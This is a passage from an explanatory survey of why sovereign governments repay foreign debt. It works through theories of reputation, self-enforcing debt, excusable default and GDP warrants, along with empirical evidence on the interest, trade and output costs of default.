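A country with no growth has nothing to gain from default if the interest rate is zero or less, and if incomes and loans grow, that limit rises to the growth rate. For a country whose income grows by 3 percent a year, the limit is an interest rate of 3 percent.

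Bulow and Rogoff take the interest rate as given, as a small country must. Hellwig and Lorenzoni ask what the rate would be if every borrower and lender in the world were equally unable to commit. Their question can be illustrated by adding a second country that receives 8 whenever the first receives 12, with a β of 0.9 for both. If courts could enforce loans, the interest rate would be about 11 percent and each country's consumption would be constant. Without courts, both countries would default at that rate, so no one would lend, and the rate that allows lending is zero.

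If the two countries can borrow equally, each may owe up to about 0.74. The rich country repays its old debt of 0.74 and lends another 0.74, which leaves it 10.53 to consume, while the poor country consumes 9.47. If the rich country defaulted, it would keep the 0.74 it owed but could not borrow in its coming poor year. To consume 9.47 in that year, it would have to save 1.47 now instead of lending 0.74, which would again leave it 10.53 to consume now. It therefore gains nothing by defaulting.

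Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove more generally that borrowing limits are the largest that borrowers will respect if and only if a country at its limit can pay off everything it owes by borrowing up to its next limit. If the interest rate is above the growth rate, debt rolled over in this way would eventually exceed the value of all the country's future income, which Bulow and Rogoff assumed to be finite. With a zero interest rate and constant income, that value is infinite, so Bulow and Rogoff's theorem does not apply. Bidian and Bejan (2012), in *Martingale properties of self-enforcing debt*, also consider the assumption of high interest rates too restrictive, because low rates can arise precisely to induce borrowers to repay.

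The same outcome is possible without any loans. Suppose an outside government issues paper notes that it will never redeem. The rich country buys all the notes for 1.47 and sells them for the same price a year later, when it is poor. Consumption is again 10.53 and 9.47. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that public debt backed by no taxes can produce any consumption and prices that self-enforcing private debt can, and vice versa. The notes are a bubble in the economist's sense, since they have value only because people expect to resell them.

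Self-enforcing debt of this kind is fragile in the same way as a bubble. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody lends, and there are others in which the debt gradually shrinks to nothing, much as money loses its value in a hyperinflation. If countries expect lenders to tighten borrowing limits later, they have less reason to repay today, so lenders must tighten the limits today.

Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis (*Self-enforcing Debt Limits and Costly Default in General Equilibrium*, preliminary draft, 2017) find that debt can no longer roll over forever if default also costs countries a small but lasting share of their income. A country will always repay a debt smaller than the present value of what default would cost it. At a zero interest rate, a permanent loss has an infinite present value, so countries could borrow without limit. The interest rate must therefore rise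 above the growth rate, and the most a country can owe is then exactly the present value of its losses from default.

If a defaulter in the two-country example loses 0.1 percent of its income every year, the interest rate rises from zero to about 1.3 percent, and each country can owe about 0.77 in a rich year, slightly more than before. The countries can still sustain debt, but a direct cost of default now supports it, as in Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem. Bidian and Bejan call bubbles a robust feature of economies without enforcement because bubbles can occur in their example under three penalties: a permanent ban on trading in financial markets, a one-period ban and a ban on borrowing. None of these penalties destroys income, so Bidian and Bejan's result does not answer the objection.

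Hellwig and Lorenzoni's explanation fits a borrower that pays a low return on its foreign debt. They mention the United States, the world's largest debtor, as an example. A poor country that keeps repaying for decades at interest rates well above its growth rate must have some other reason to repay.

### A reputation that reaches beyond lending

Cole and Kehoe accept that a defaulter can save safely at the market rate, but they reject the idea that a default matters only to lenders. In their *Quarterly Review* article, a government owes its bankers 1.05 every second year. It also hires workers every year and pays them after the work is done. If it breaks a promise to either group, both refuse to deal with it.

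Suppose the workers produce output worth one and a half times their wages. With a wage bill of 0.2, the government earns 0.1 a year from their work. If it cheats both the bankers and the workers, it saves 1.25, made up of 1.05 in debt and 0.2 in wages. It then loses 0.1 in every later year, which at 5 percent interest is worth 2 today, so it repays. With a wage bill of 0.1, it would save 1.15 and lose only 1, so it would cheat. Repayment therefore requires the other relationship to be large enough compared with the debt.

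To help sustain repayment, a relationship that default would damage must also last. Adding a second group of bankers doubles both the gain and the loss from default, so it doesn't change the government's incentive to repay. Cole and Kehoe suggest that a joint project to build a single space station would fail as well, because good relations lose their value once the station is finished. Dealings with workers or investors recur every year, so good relations with them remain valuable.

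The weakness of this version is that the workers might not care whether the government repays its bankers. If they keep working as long as they get their own wages, the government has no reason to repay its loans, and this is also an equilibrium. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, explain why the workers would care. They assume the relationship has a known last date and there is a small chance that the government is honest, meaning that breaking any contract would greatly distress it. A government that defaults on its bankers reveals that it is not honest. The workers then know it would cheat them on the last date, so they will not work for it then or, by backward induction, on any earlier date.

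An ordinary government therefore imitates an honest one until the end is near. If wages take two thirds of output and workers initially see a 1 percent chance that the government is honest, it will pay them with certainty until the last 11 periods, however long the whole relationship lasts. Until shortly before the end, a patient government with a long horizon can borrow as much as it could with enforceable contracts. When lending is the only relationship, the same small chance of honesty supports almost no debt. The relationship with workers makes the additional borrowing possible, without the advance agreement that states need to link issues by treaty.

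Cole and Kehoe's example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalized. Capital flight accelerated, although paying less abroad should have reduced the government's need for revenue. In 1987 he announced a plan to nationalize banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe conclude that investors had been right to draw lessons from his earlier conduct. But García broke his promises to lenders and oil companies at almost the same time, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the default. A clearer test would be a government that defaulted on foreign lenders but honored every other contract. If investors and allies ignored that default, it would be evidence against the theory.

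The result also depends on whether people expect a government that is honest with one group to be honest with others. If they believe that some governments respect their own citizens but not foreign banks, workers would learn little from a default. Cole and Kehoe reply that the result holds even with many types of government, as long as at least one type would hate to break either kind of contract, with workers or with banks. They apply the same reasoning to a defence pact, in which a state helps an ally at war, even though helping hurts it, to preserve its reputation for keeping promises.

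However, a country that loses its reputation may regain it, because governments change. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models a government that switches between a committed type, which cannot default, and an opportunistic type, which can. Lenders do not see which type is in power. The opportunistic type borrows just as the committed type would until it defaults at a random time. Lenders then know that the government is opportunistic, but as the years pass, it becomes more likely that a committed type has replaced it.

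A country's debt and the price of its bonds therefore rise with the time since its last default. In Amador and Phelan's model, the country "graduates" after a finite period, and its bond prices are constant from then on. The model is meant to explain why some countries default repeatedly, why those countries run into trouble at debt levels that others can sustain, and why a few eventually escape. In an earlier version of the paper, only the committed type ever reduces its debt on balance. An opportunistic government pays its old lenders while new ones are still lending it more, so it never reaches the point at which Bulow and Rogoff's borrower stops paying. The theory would be wrong if, among similar countries, one that defaulted last year could borrow as cheaply as one that defaulted ten years ago.

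### Gaps in a defaulter's insurance

Bulow and Rogoff conceded that reputation might support a limited debt if the defaulter could not insure itself fully. Suppose a country's income each year is 12 or 8 with equal probability. Its lenders collect 2.1 in every good year and pay out 1.9 in every bad one, so it always consumes 9.9. If it defaults in a good year and deposits the 2.1 at 5 percent, it has about 2.2 a year later. That covers one bad year, but if another follows, the country has only about 8.3 to live on. It could build up a larger balance, but it would have to consume less in the meantime. When deposits are the only alternative, a country that loses its lenders is less well insured, and this can give it enough reason to repay some debt.

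A country that defaults could still protect itself with insurance written for its own risks, but Wolfgang Pesendorfer limited the defaulter to assets that already trade on world markets. As Cole and Kehoe describe his 1992 paper, the country must also hold a positive amount of each asset. A copper exporter, for instance, might want to protect itself by selling shares in copper companies short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. The defaulter cannot do this, because a short sale is a promise to deliver the shares and nobody accepts a defaulter's promise. Even if a trusted investor could use the world's assets to cover every risk, a defaulter may have to bear some of it, and that prospect may induce the country to repay.

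Hellwig and Lorenzoni also cite work that changes the assumptions about the borrower's preferences instead of those about the assets. A government whose preferences are inconsistent over time may spend savings meant for bad years, so the freedom to save is worth less to it.

A country's limited access to insurance can support debt only if lenders cover risks that the available assets do not. A loan with a fixed repayment gives no more protection against bad luck than a deposit does, so lenders have to accept lower repayments when the country does badly. This explanation also implies that countries can borrow more against the risk of civil war than against a fall in the price of oil, which they can insure against in advance. If a government fully insured its export earnings and could still borrow as much as before, something else would have to explain its debt.

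### Selling the debt back to residents

All these explanations assume that a foreign lender holds the loan until it falls due. Broner, Martin and Ventura (2006), in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, point out that the lender can sell it first. A government willing to default on foreigners may still want to repay its own residents, in which case a resident will buy the debt.

Suppose each resident of a country has an income of 8 this year and 12 next year. At a zero interest rate, each borrows 2 from abroad. Next year the government could refuse to enforce payments to foreigners, and its residents would consume 12 instead of 10. The foreigners foresee this and offer their bonds for sale before the government decides. Suppose one resident buys bonds worth 4 at full price and another buys none. The first now has 8 in cash and the second has 12. If the government enforces payments between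 residents, each pays the 2 he owes and the first collects 4, so both end up with 10. If it does not, the first has 8 and the second has 12. The total is 20 in both cases, so the government can only redistribute income, and a government that cares about average welfare prefers the equal outcome. It therefore enforces the debts, and the foreigners have already received their money by selling the bonds.

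The residents would do better if they all refused to buy, since each could then consume 12 and the foreigners would lose everything. But if the bonds were nearly worthless, any one resident could buy many of them for almost nothing and collect the full value from the others. Competition between buyers therefore drives the price back up to the full value. This prisoner's dilemma costs the residents money next year, but without it foreigners would never have lent to them. Broner and colleagues show that the result holds for many countries, periods and kinds of shock, and that an arbitrarily small penalty for default makes it the only equilibrium.

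The argument requires markets in which foreigners can sell easily and governments do not interfere. Trading costs, buyers large enough to affect the price and government restrictions on purchases can all reduce how much a country can borrow. Better markets should therefore expand lending even if the penalties for default stay the same, and bonds should move from foreigners to residents as a default approaches. A default that mainly hit foreign holders who had been free to sell to residents would count against the theory. The theory also explains little of the lending that Eaton and Gersovitz first set out to understand because, as Broner and colleagues acknowledge, poor countries in the early 1980s borrowed mostly through loans from groups of banks, which were difficult to resell.

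## Excused default and promises that depend on circumstances

Most of the models so far treat a missed payment as a breach. Grossman and Van Huyck (1988), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, start from three facts that fit this view poorly. Governments default in recognizably bad times, usually still pay part of what they owe, and can usually borrow again soon afterwards. Grossman and Van Huyck infer that lenders never expected full payment in all circumstances. In their model, a sovereign loan is a contingent claim, an asset whose payout depends on events, even if the written contract promises a fixed sum. An excusable default is non-payment in circumstances that lenders had implicitly accepted, and it does not harm the borrower's reputation. Repudiation is non-payment without such an excuse, and it ends the borrower's access to credit.

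### The price of an excuse

Lenders set interest rates high enough to cover the defaults they expect to excuse. Suppose that four years in five are good and that a country repays a loan of 1 only in good years. To earn 5 percent on average, lenders need a payment R such that 0.8R = 1.05, so R is 1.3125. The country pays 31.25 percent interest in good years, but its lenders average only the 5 percent they would earn on a safe loan.

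Most of that interest is an insurance premium. If the country renews the loan every year, in a good year it pays 1.3125 and receives 1, a net cost of 0.3125. In a bad year it receives 1 and pays nothing. Averaged over all years, it loses 0.25 a year from the good years and gains 0.20 from the bad ones, and the 0.05 difference is ordinary interest. Grossman and Van Huyck describe the loan as an indemnity paid in advance, because lenders hand over the money before anyone knows whether the next year will be good or bad.

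The country is tempted to repudiate only in good years, because nothing is due in bad ones. Suppose income is 12 in good years and 8 in bad ones, and utility is again logarithmic. A country that honors the arrangement consumes about 11.7 in good years and 9 in bad ones. If it repudiates in a good year, it consumes 12 that year but has only its own income from then on. The country will therefore pay what it owes if its discount factor, β, is at least about 0.92.

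Partial default appears when income can take more than two values. If income is 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability, full insurance requires payments of 0, 2 and 4. The average payment is 2, so lenders advance about 1.9 each year, and the country consumes about 9.9 whatever its income. It defaults completely only when income is 8. But a country needs a β of about 0.98 to be willing to pay 4 in the best year. Lenders expect a smaller payment in the best year from a less patient government, so they lend it less. In the simplest such case, the government keeps the extra income in the best years but is still fully insured against differences among the other years.

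Governments in this model sometimes default excusably but never repudiate, because lenders here also keep to a credit ceiling. The model assumes that a country without lenders cannot insure itself by saving, the assumption Bulow and Rogoff attacked. It also assumes that lenders can tell a bad year from a good one.

### When lenders cannot check the excuse

If lenders can't observe the government's income, it can claim a bad year every year, so they may demand proof. Suppose an audit costs 0.1 and lenders pay for one whenever the government claims a bad year. The payment in good years, R, must now satisfy 0.8R = 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.1, so auditing raises R by only 0.025, to 1.3375.

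If no audit is possible, lenders have to penalize every missed payment, and the penalty must cost the borrower at least the 1.3125 that the borrower could save by lying. An honest borrower suffers this penalty one year in five, so the penalty costs an average of about 0.26 per loan, compared with 0.02 for the audits.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed the same problem in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell, so a low price may mean either weak demand or cheating. If the price falls far enough, the firms start a price war, then return to cooperation after a while. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms have to fight these wars anyway, because they would have a reason to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

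In Atkeson (1991), *International Lending with Moral Hazard and Risk of Repudiation*, lenders can see a country's output but not whether its government invested the loan or consumed it. Low output may therefore be a sign that the government consumed it. Under the best available contract, money flows out of the country when its output is lowest, the opposite of what insurance would require. In the 1987 version of the paper, lenders keep lending after low output, but they require repayments so large relative to new loans that the country is indifferent between paying and repudiating. The country starts to gain from borrowing again only when its output recovers.

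Atkeson's result resembles events in the mid-1980s, when many poor countries paid foreign lenders more than they received from them, although their output had fallen sharply. In a contrasting result by Worrall, which Atkeson cites, payments can vary with output and lenders have no doubts about the borrower's investment. The borrower's consumption eventually becomes steady, so the risk of repudiation cannot by itself explain why debt crises recur. By this reasoning, lenders can safely excuse a country after a hurricane, which no government causes, but they have reason to be stricter about a recession.

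### Hard and soft defaults

*The output costs of hard and soft sovereign default* (Trebesch and Zabel, 2017) finds that a cooperative default costs a country less than a defiant one, as we would expect if lenders and investors distinguish excuses from repudiation. The article's 2016 working paper covers 61 developing and emerging countries between 1980 and 2009, of which 25 defaulted, in 31 separate crises. An index from 1 to 10 rates how each government treated its private foreign creditors in each year of a crisis. The rating rises by a point for each of nine actions, such as suspending payments without consultation, refusing to negotiate or threatening to repudiate.

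In the 16 harder defaults, output per person fell by about 7 percent in the first year, and five years later it was still more than 5 percent below its pre-crisis level. In the 15 softer ones, it barely fell and soon recovered. After controlling for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends and other influences on growth, Trebesch and Zabel find that each extra point on the index is associated with 0.57 percentage points less growth per year. The Dominican Republic scored 7 in 1990 and 1 in 2005, and that six-point gap corresponds to more than 3 percentage points of growth in each year of default. Defaults scoring below 4 show no statistically significant loss, and the effect of harsh conduct fades after the crisis.

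Trebesch and Zabel do not claim that harsh conduct caused the losses. Past growth does not predict how a government will treat its creditors, which counts against the idea that a slump leads to harsh conduct later. But the same shock could make a government poorer and more aggressive in the same year. They also note that they do not compare excusable with inexcusable defaults. The index measures how a government behaved, not whether it had a good reason. Argentina's 2001 default counts as hard, although the country had been in recession since 1998. A direct test of Grossman and Van Huyck would compare governments that behaved alike but had different reasons for not paying.

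### Excuses in writing

A government can also write the contingency into its bonds. Argentina did this when it restructured its debt in 2005 and 2010, though it promised to pay more in good times instead of less in bad ones. *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023), a High Court judgment in a later dispute, describes how this came about. The economy ministry expected long-run growth of about 3 percent a year, while some creditors expected 4.5 or 5 percent and thought Argentina could afford to pay more. To settle this difference, the government added securities (often called GDP warrants) that paid out only if the economy exceeded a set size and grew faster than a set rate. Argentina went on to pay about $10 billion on them. It owed nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was only 0.85 and 1.9 percent.

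In March 2014 Argentina published new GDP figures with 2004 instead of 1993 as the base year, and it made no payment for 2013. Four investors sued. Picken decided in their favor on the wording of the contract and declined to rule on their allegation that Argentina had produced the figures in bad faith. The court awarded €1.33 billion, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award in June 2024 (39 Essex Chambers, *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities*, 2024). The Supreme Court then refused to hear the case (*Buenos Aires Times*, *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case*).

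Argentina did not pay the judgment promptly. In March 2026 the claimants' lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, put the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion in their *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026). The claimants had just applied for another €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022, arguing that Argentina still calculates its GDP incorrectly. In June, Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (2026) reported that Argentina had settled with two other creditors, which the International Monetary Fund had expected to happen before new talks about the warrants.

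The design made the dispute likely because the borrower measured its own GDP and owed the largest payments in good years, when Grossman and Van Huyck expect the temptation not to pay to be greatest. The delay also defeated the purpose of the securities, because it left Argentina facing a payment for 2013 growth during a crisis. Inflation was close to 300 percent by the time of the appeal, and Argentina's lawyers argued that paying could endanger the rest of its debt service, according to *Argentina loses appeal to overturn $1.7 bln bill in UK securities case* (Reuters, 2024).

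A formula can also give the wrong result even when nobody disputes the data. Ukraine issued GDP warrants in 2015. Its economy shrank by more than a quarter in 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion, and grew by about 5 percent in 2023. Under the formula, that growth triggered a payment, as if 2023 had been a good year. Ukraine withheld the payment in June 2025, and that December the holders agreed to exchange their warrants for bonds.

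Natural disasters are easier to write into a contract. The bonds that Grenada issued in its 2015 restructuring let it postpone payments after a severe hurricane, and the trigger depends on a regional insurance fund's estimate of the damage, which the government does not control. Grenada used the clause after Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024. Barbados has similar terms in its restructured bonds, and since 2023 the World Bank has offered small states a pause in loan payments after a disaster. These clauses postpone payments without cancelling them, so they cost lenders little but provide less insurance than excused default does in Grossman and Van Huyck's model.

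### Why written excuses are rare

Apart from disaster clauses, contingent terms appear mostly in restructurings. Payments on the bonds that Sri Lanka issued in its December 2024 restructuring, for example, depend on its later GDP. It is puzzling that governments seldom use such terms when they borrow in normal times if lenders already accept excuses, because a written clause could take effect at once, while the average crisis in Trebesch and Zabel's sample lasted 6.3 years.

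Lenders may fear, as in Atkeson's model, that a government with a guaranteed excuse will take less care of its economy. A government that asks for unusual protection may also seem to be expecting trouble. Investors demand a higher return on an unfamiliar bond that is hard to value and resell, and the government that agrees to pay it may be out of office before it needs the excuse. The first two problems apply much less to clauses tied to hurricanes than to those tied to GDP, which may be why disaster clauses have spread further among official lenders.

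The long negotiations may serve as proof that a government cannot easily pay, since one that could would rather do so than spend years in default. If so, lenders do excuse some defaults but have trouble telling which ones deserve it. That would count more against Grossman and Van Huyck's assumption that everyone can see a borrower's circumstances than against the idea of excusable default.

### Escape clauses in treaties

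Governments that sign treaties face a similar problem, because each knows more than its partners do about the political pressure it is under at home. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, propose that states put a price on the excuse instead of trying to check it. An escape clause lets a state under unusual pressure suspend its obligations for a time, at a cost agreed in advance. (Safeguards in trade agreements are the usual example.)

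Suppose the two states from the basic condition have the same yearly payoffs as before: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each after a breakdown, and 5 for a state that cheats alone, while its partner gets 0. Each year, each state now also has a one-in-ten chance of a political crisis that raises its reward for cheating to 9, and the two never have a crisis in the same year. Both have a δ of 0.7.

Under a rigid agreement, both states comply in ordinary years. A state in a crisis can expect about 10 in present value from complying, even if nobody breaks the agreement later. Breaking it brings 9 at once and 1 a year afterwards, worth about 11.3 in total. The agreement therefore collapses in the first crisis, which comes on average in the fifth year.

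The agreement can also include a clause that lets a state break the rules for one year if it pays its partner 3. In a crisis, the state keeps 6, its partner ends up with the usual 3, and cooperation resumes the next year. Paying is worth 13.7 to the state in crisis, so it pays even though nobody can compel it. At the outset, the agreement with the clause is worth 11 to each state, compared with about 8.6 without it.

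The clause works only within a range of prices. If it cost less than 2, states would use it in ordinary years too. If it cost more than about 5.4, a state in crisis would break the treaty rather than pay, just as it would under the rigid agreement. Within that range, nobody has to verify the crisis, because only a state in crisis would find the clause worth paying for. The other parties still need to know whether the state has paid. Rosendorff and Milner see providing that information, rather than compelling payment, as the main job of an international institution.

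## What governments lose when they default

Theories of repayment differ over what a defaulting government loses. Eaton and Gersovitz emphasize future loans, Bulow and Rogoff the harm that creditors can do, and Cole and Kehoe the trust of everyone else who deals with the government. Each loss should show up in interest rates, trade or output, but it is hard to tell how much of it default causes. Most governments default in bad times, when trade and output would have fallen anyway, so a simple comparison with other countries overstates the damage. But governments choose whether to default, and those with the most to lose try hardest to avoid it, so the defaults that happen may do less damage than the ones governments avoid.

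### Interest rates and access to credit

For about thirty years, most studies found that defaulters paid little more for later loans and often borrowed again within two years. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that economists had missed the penalty by treating all defaults alike. They collected the terms of all 180 restructurings of government debt to foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, and calculated the haircut in each. This is the share of the debt's value that creditors lose when they exchange old claims for new ones, counting delays in payment as well as cuts in the sum owed. The average haircut was 37 percent, but half were either below 23 percent or above 53 percent.

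Cruces and Trebesch then compared monthly bond yields from 1993 to 2010 in 47 countries, 23 of which had restructured their debts. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. When they recorded only whether a country had restructured, they found the familiar short-lived effect. Interest rates were 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year after a restructuring and about 1.5 points higher in the second, with no clear effect after that. When they used the size of the haircut instead, the effect lasted. A haircut of 40 percent, roughly the average in this group, was associated with interest rates 2.7 points higher in the first year and still 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

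Even so, the extra interest is small compared with the debt relief. Suppose a restructuring cuts the value of a debt from 100 to 60. The government would save 40 and pay about 5 in extra interest over five years, even if it had to refinance the whole 60 at the higher rates every year. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) reports a similar finding by Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer for the years before 1914. A defaulter's interest rate rose by 5 percentage points, but a year after a settlement it was only 0.9 points higher than it would otherwise have been. They judged this penalty too small to deter default systematically.

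Losing access to credit is a heavier penalty. Cruces and Trebesch studied 67 restructurings that ended debt crises. Governments took an average of 5.1 years to borrow abroad again, with a median of 3. The wait averaged 2.3 years after haircuts below 30 percent and 6.1 years after larger ones. After a haircut above 60 percent, a country had a better than even chance of still being shut out ten years later. These waits are counted from the settlement, and the crises in Trebesch and Zabel's sample had lasted 6.3 years on average before they ended. Adding the two averages gives about eleven years, close to the thirteen that would induce the patient government in the 12-and-8 example to repay, though that example assumes the government cannot save abroad.

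Countries that impose large haircuts may be in worse shape, which would make lenders wary regardless of the haircut. Cruces and Trebesch control for debt, growth, credit ratings and political risk, and the pattern holds when they leave out the poorest, most indebted countries. But they cannot tell whether lenders are punishing defaulters, revising their opinion of them, or doing neither. Some governments may also stay out of the market because they need to borrow less after a large write-off.

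In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz examines lenders' opinions over three centuries. He argues that investors are wary of new borrowers and offer better terms as a government builds up a record of payment. A government's reputation changes most when it acts against expectations. It improves if the government keeps paying through a crisis in which investors expected a default, and worsens if the government defaults without such an excuse. A government that has defaulted can restore its reputation by settling with its creditors. Tomz finds little evidence that creditors acted together to punish defaulters. His account explains how lenders set their terms better than it explains why governments repay, since a government may value better terms but value the money it would save by defaulting more.

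### Borrowers that creditors could not punish

A more direct test would be a borrower whose only penalty for default was the loss of credit. In the 1820s and 1830s, American states borrowed heavily, partly from abroad, to build canals and railroads and to found banks. By 1841 they owed $198 million. In that year and the next, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, explains that creditors could do little in response. The Eleventh Amendment kept foreign creditors from obtaining payment in the federal courts, and a foreign power could not blockade a single state or stop trading with it, because the states belonged to one large and integrated country. Most of the defaulters still repaid in full eventually, and English concludes that they did so to keep their access to capital markets.

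According to *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, four of the nine defaulting states repudiated all or part of their debts, and three renegotiated them substantially. The paper attributes the states' conduct to the taxes available to them. States on the eastern seaboard had been able to avoid property taxes, which were politically difficult, while frontier states had to rely on them. Pennsylvania and Maryland defaulted because they raised taxes late, but their defaults were temporary. Several Southern states had issued bonds to banks and never expected to pay the interest themselves, and they often repudiated the debt when the banks failed.

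These differences help explain which states could pay, but they do not undermine English's main point. Legislators in Pennsylvania and Maryland imposed unpopular taxes to pay creditors who could not force them to pay. But there are too few cases to tell how much the legislators were motivated by access to future loans and how much by a wider concern for their state's reputation among settlers, merchants and investors.

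### Trade after default

Bulow and Rogoff suspected that the main penalty for default was lost trade. Andrew Rose tested this with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, the distance between them and other lasting features. Using several decades of postwar data, he found that trade between a debtor and its creditors fell by about 8 percent a year after the debtor renegotiated its debts, and the effect lasted around fifteen years. As Mitchener and Weidenmier point out, Rose did not identify the mechanism. Creditor governments might have imposed sanctions, or banks might have stopped financing shipments.

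If sanctions caused the fall in trade after a default, a defaulter's trade with its creditors should fall by more than its trade with other countries. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, found that it does not. They also found little sign that the major creditor countries acted together. The trade result is strong evidence against deliberate sanctions, but it does not rule out a general loss of trade credit, which would reduce a defaulter's trade with all its partners. Foreign direct investment, however, declines mostly from creditor countries after a default. That could be punishment, or it could mean that investors there lost money or followed the default more closely.

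A fall in trade can also deter default even if no one intends it as punishment. If importers and exporters expect to lose their credit after a default, the government has a reason to pay, whether a foreign ministry or a cautious bank would cut them off. Consistent with this, estimates that use geography to isolate the effect of trade on debt find that more open countries borrow more and at lower rates.

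### Gunboats and foreign control of taxes

Before 1914, foreign powers responded to some defaults with military pressure or by taking control of the debtor's finances. Mitchener and Weidenmier call such a response a "supersanction." They count 43 defaults in 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. Twelve of these, or roughly one in four, led to supersanctions, and in six more, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land.

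Venezuela faced military retaliation after it stopped paying its debts around the time of a revolution, in which foreigners also lost property. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports, and the Germans bombarded a fort. President Castro gave in in February 1903. A tribunal at The Hague later ruled that the three blockading powers should be paid before other claimants, rewarding them for enforcing their claims.

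Egypt lost control of its finances after it defaulted in 1876. Its foreign debt had quadrupled in less than twenty years. After Britain occupied the country in 1882, British officials reorganized tax collection and limited spending. About ten years after the debt settlement, Egypt's debt had fallen from ten times annual tax revenue to five, and the government could borrow at roughly half the old interest rate.

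Mitchener and Weidenmier applied a gravity model to this period too, with about 9,700 yearly observations on 322 pairs of countries. They found no general decline in trade after a default, though trade did fall where foreign powers intervened. Defaulters' trade with Britain, the main creditor, was higher than the model would otherwise predict.

| Country or region | Intervention | Estimated fall in trade |
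|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Naval blockade, 1902 | About 30 percent |
| Central America | American threat to intervene, from 1904 | About 30 percent (with the United States) |
| Egypt | British control of finances | 42 to 47 percent |
| Greece | International control of finances | About 20 percent |
| Turkey | European control of revenues | Up to 26 percent |

The Turkish estimate is statistically significant in only one of two versions of the model. The causes of these losses, apart from the blockade, are also uncertain. Mitchener and Weidenmier suggest that rulers could no longer borrow to import luxuries, and that stricter customs officials drove merchants to smuggle.

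The countries affected were in default for almost half of the period before the interventions and almost none of the period afterwards. Their interest rates fell by about 8 percentage points relative to Britain's. To rule out a worldwide decline in risk, Mitchener and Weidenmier subtract the change in rates for Chile, a reliable payer, and most of the fall remains. But the comparison with Chile cannot show what an ordinary settlement would have achieved. Flandreau and Zumer's figures suggest that settling a debt, by whatever means, removed most of the penalty in interest rates. Mitchener and Weidenmier accept that they have no true counterfactual and that the great powers usually intervened where they also had strategic interests.

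Bond prices give better evidence of deterrence when they respond to a threat. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would police the region around the Caribbean and ensure that governments there met their obligations. In *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004) find that the bond prices of countries in the American sphere of influence rose by an average of 74 percent over the following year. Investors evidently believed that American power made repayment more likely.

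Tomz denies that military threats made governments repay. The two sides disagree partly about why creditor countries used force. If Britain joined a blockade on behalf of its injured subjects, or to keep a rival in check, the blockade is poor evidence that Britain would fight for bondholders. But a finance minister deciding whether to default had to consider the chance that gunboats would come, whatever the reason.

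The two kinds of supersanction, gunboats and foreign financial control, had different effects on new lending. Mitchener and Weidenmier find that only Egypt, Greece and Turkey, which lost control of their finances for 15 to 32 years, went on to borrow large amounts. Sending gunboats recovered old debts but did not restore credit. This suggests that lenders valued foreign officials' control over taxes and spending, a form of external enforcement, at least as much as the threat of punishment.

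### Output and firms at home

Modern governments seldom face anything of this kind, but their economies usually shrink around the time of a default. To isolate how much of the decline default causes, economists need something that changes the risk of default without directly changing the economy. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Hébert and Schreger, 2017) uses an American court case. Creditors who had refused Argentina's debt restructuring, led by the hedge fund NML Capital, asked the courts to stop Argentina from paying other bondholders unless it paid them too. Each ruling in the creditors' favor made a new default more likely, although nothing else about the Argentine economy had changed that day.

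For each of these 15 rulings, Hébert and Schreger estimated the change in the probability of default from the price of credit default swaps, which insure against non-payment. In an example from Columbia Business School, the probability is 66 percent at 9:30 a.m. and 76 percent after a ruling at 10 a.m. On average, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of default reduced the value of Argentine shares by 6 percent and the currency by about 1 percent. Default risk and share prices also move together on ordinary days, when news about the economy may drive both. Hébert and Schreger used those days as a baseline and attributed the additional joint movement on ruling days to default.

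Share prices measure what investors expect to happen to listed companies, which may differ from what happens to the country. In a draft from December 2015, Hébert and Schreger estimated that a completely unexpected default would reduce a measure of the present value of output growth by between 5.9 and 10.9 percent. In the 12-and-8 example, a permanent loss of 1 percent of income supported a debt of about a fifth of a year's income. If the lower estimate meant a permanent loss of 5.9 percent of output, it would support a debt of more than a year's income.

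This default was unusual, however, because a court blocked payments that the government was willing to make, in the middle of a bitter legal dispute. A ruling may have hurt Argentine companies in other ways, such as by making American courts seem more hostile to Argentina. Trebesch and Zabel found that output barely fell after the more cooperative defaults, so some of the damage may come from the conflict and not from the missed payments.

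Much of the loss can also arise inside the country. Domestic banks often hold large amounts of their own government's bonds, and a default that wipes out part of their capital forces them to lend less. Private credit falls after defaults, and it falls most where banks hold more government bonds and the financial system is more developed. Governments in those countries also default less often, perhaps because they fear the damage. But the causation can run the other way, since rescuing failed banks has pushed governments into default. Politicians also have a personal reason to avoid default, because governing parties tend to lose votes afterwards and finance ministers tend to lose their jobs, though voters may be reacting to the recession as much as to the default. Neither the fall in lending nor the political damage depends on foreign punishment. A government could avoid some of the fall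 in lending by compensating its own banks, if it could identify which bonds they held.

### What lenders earn

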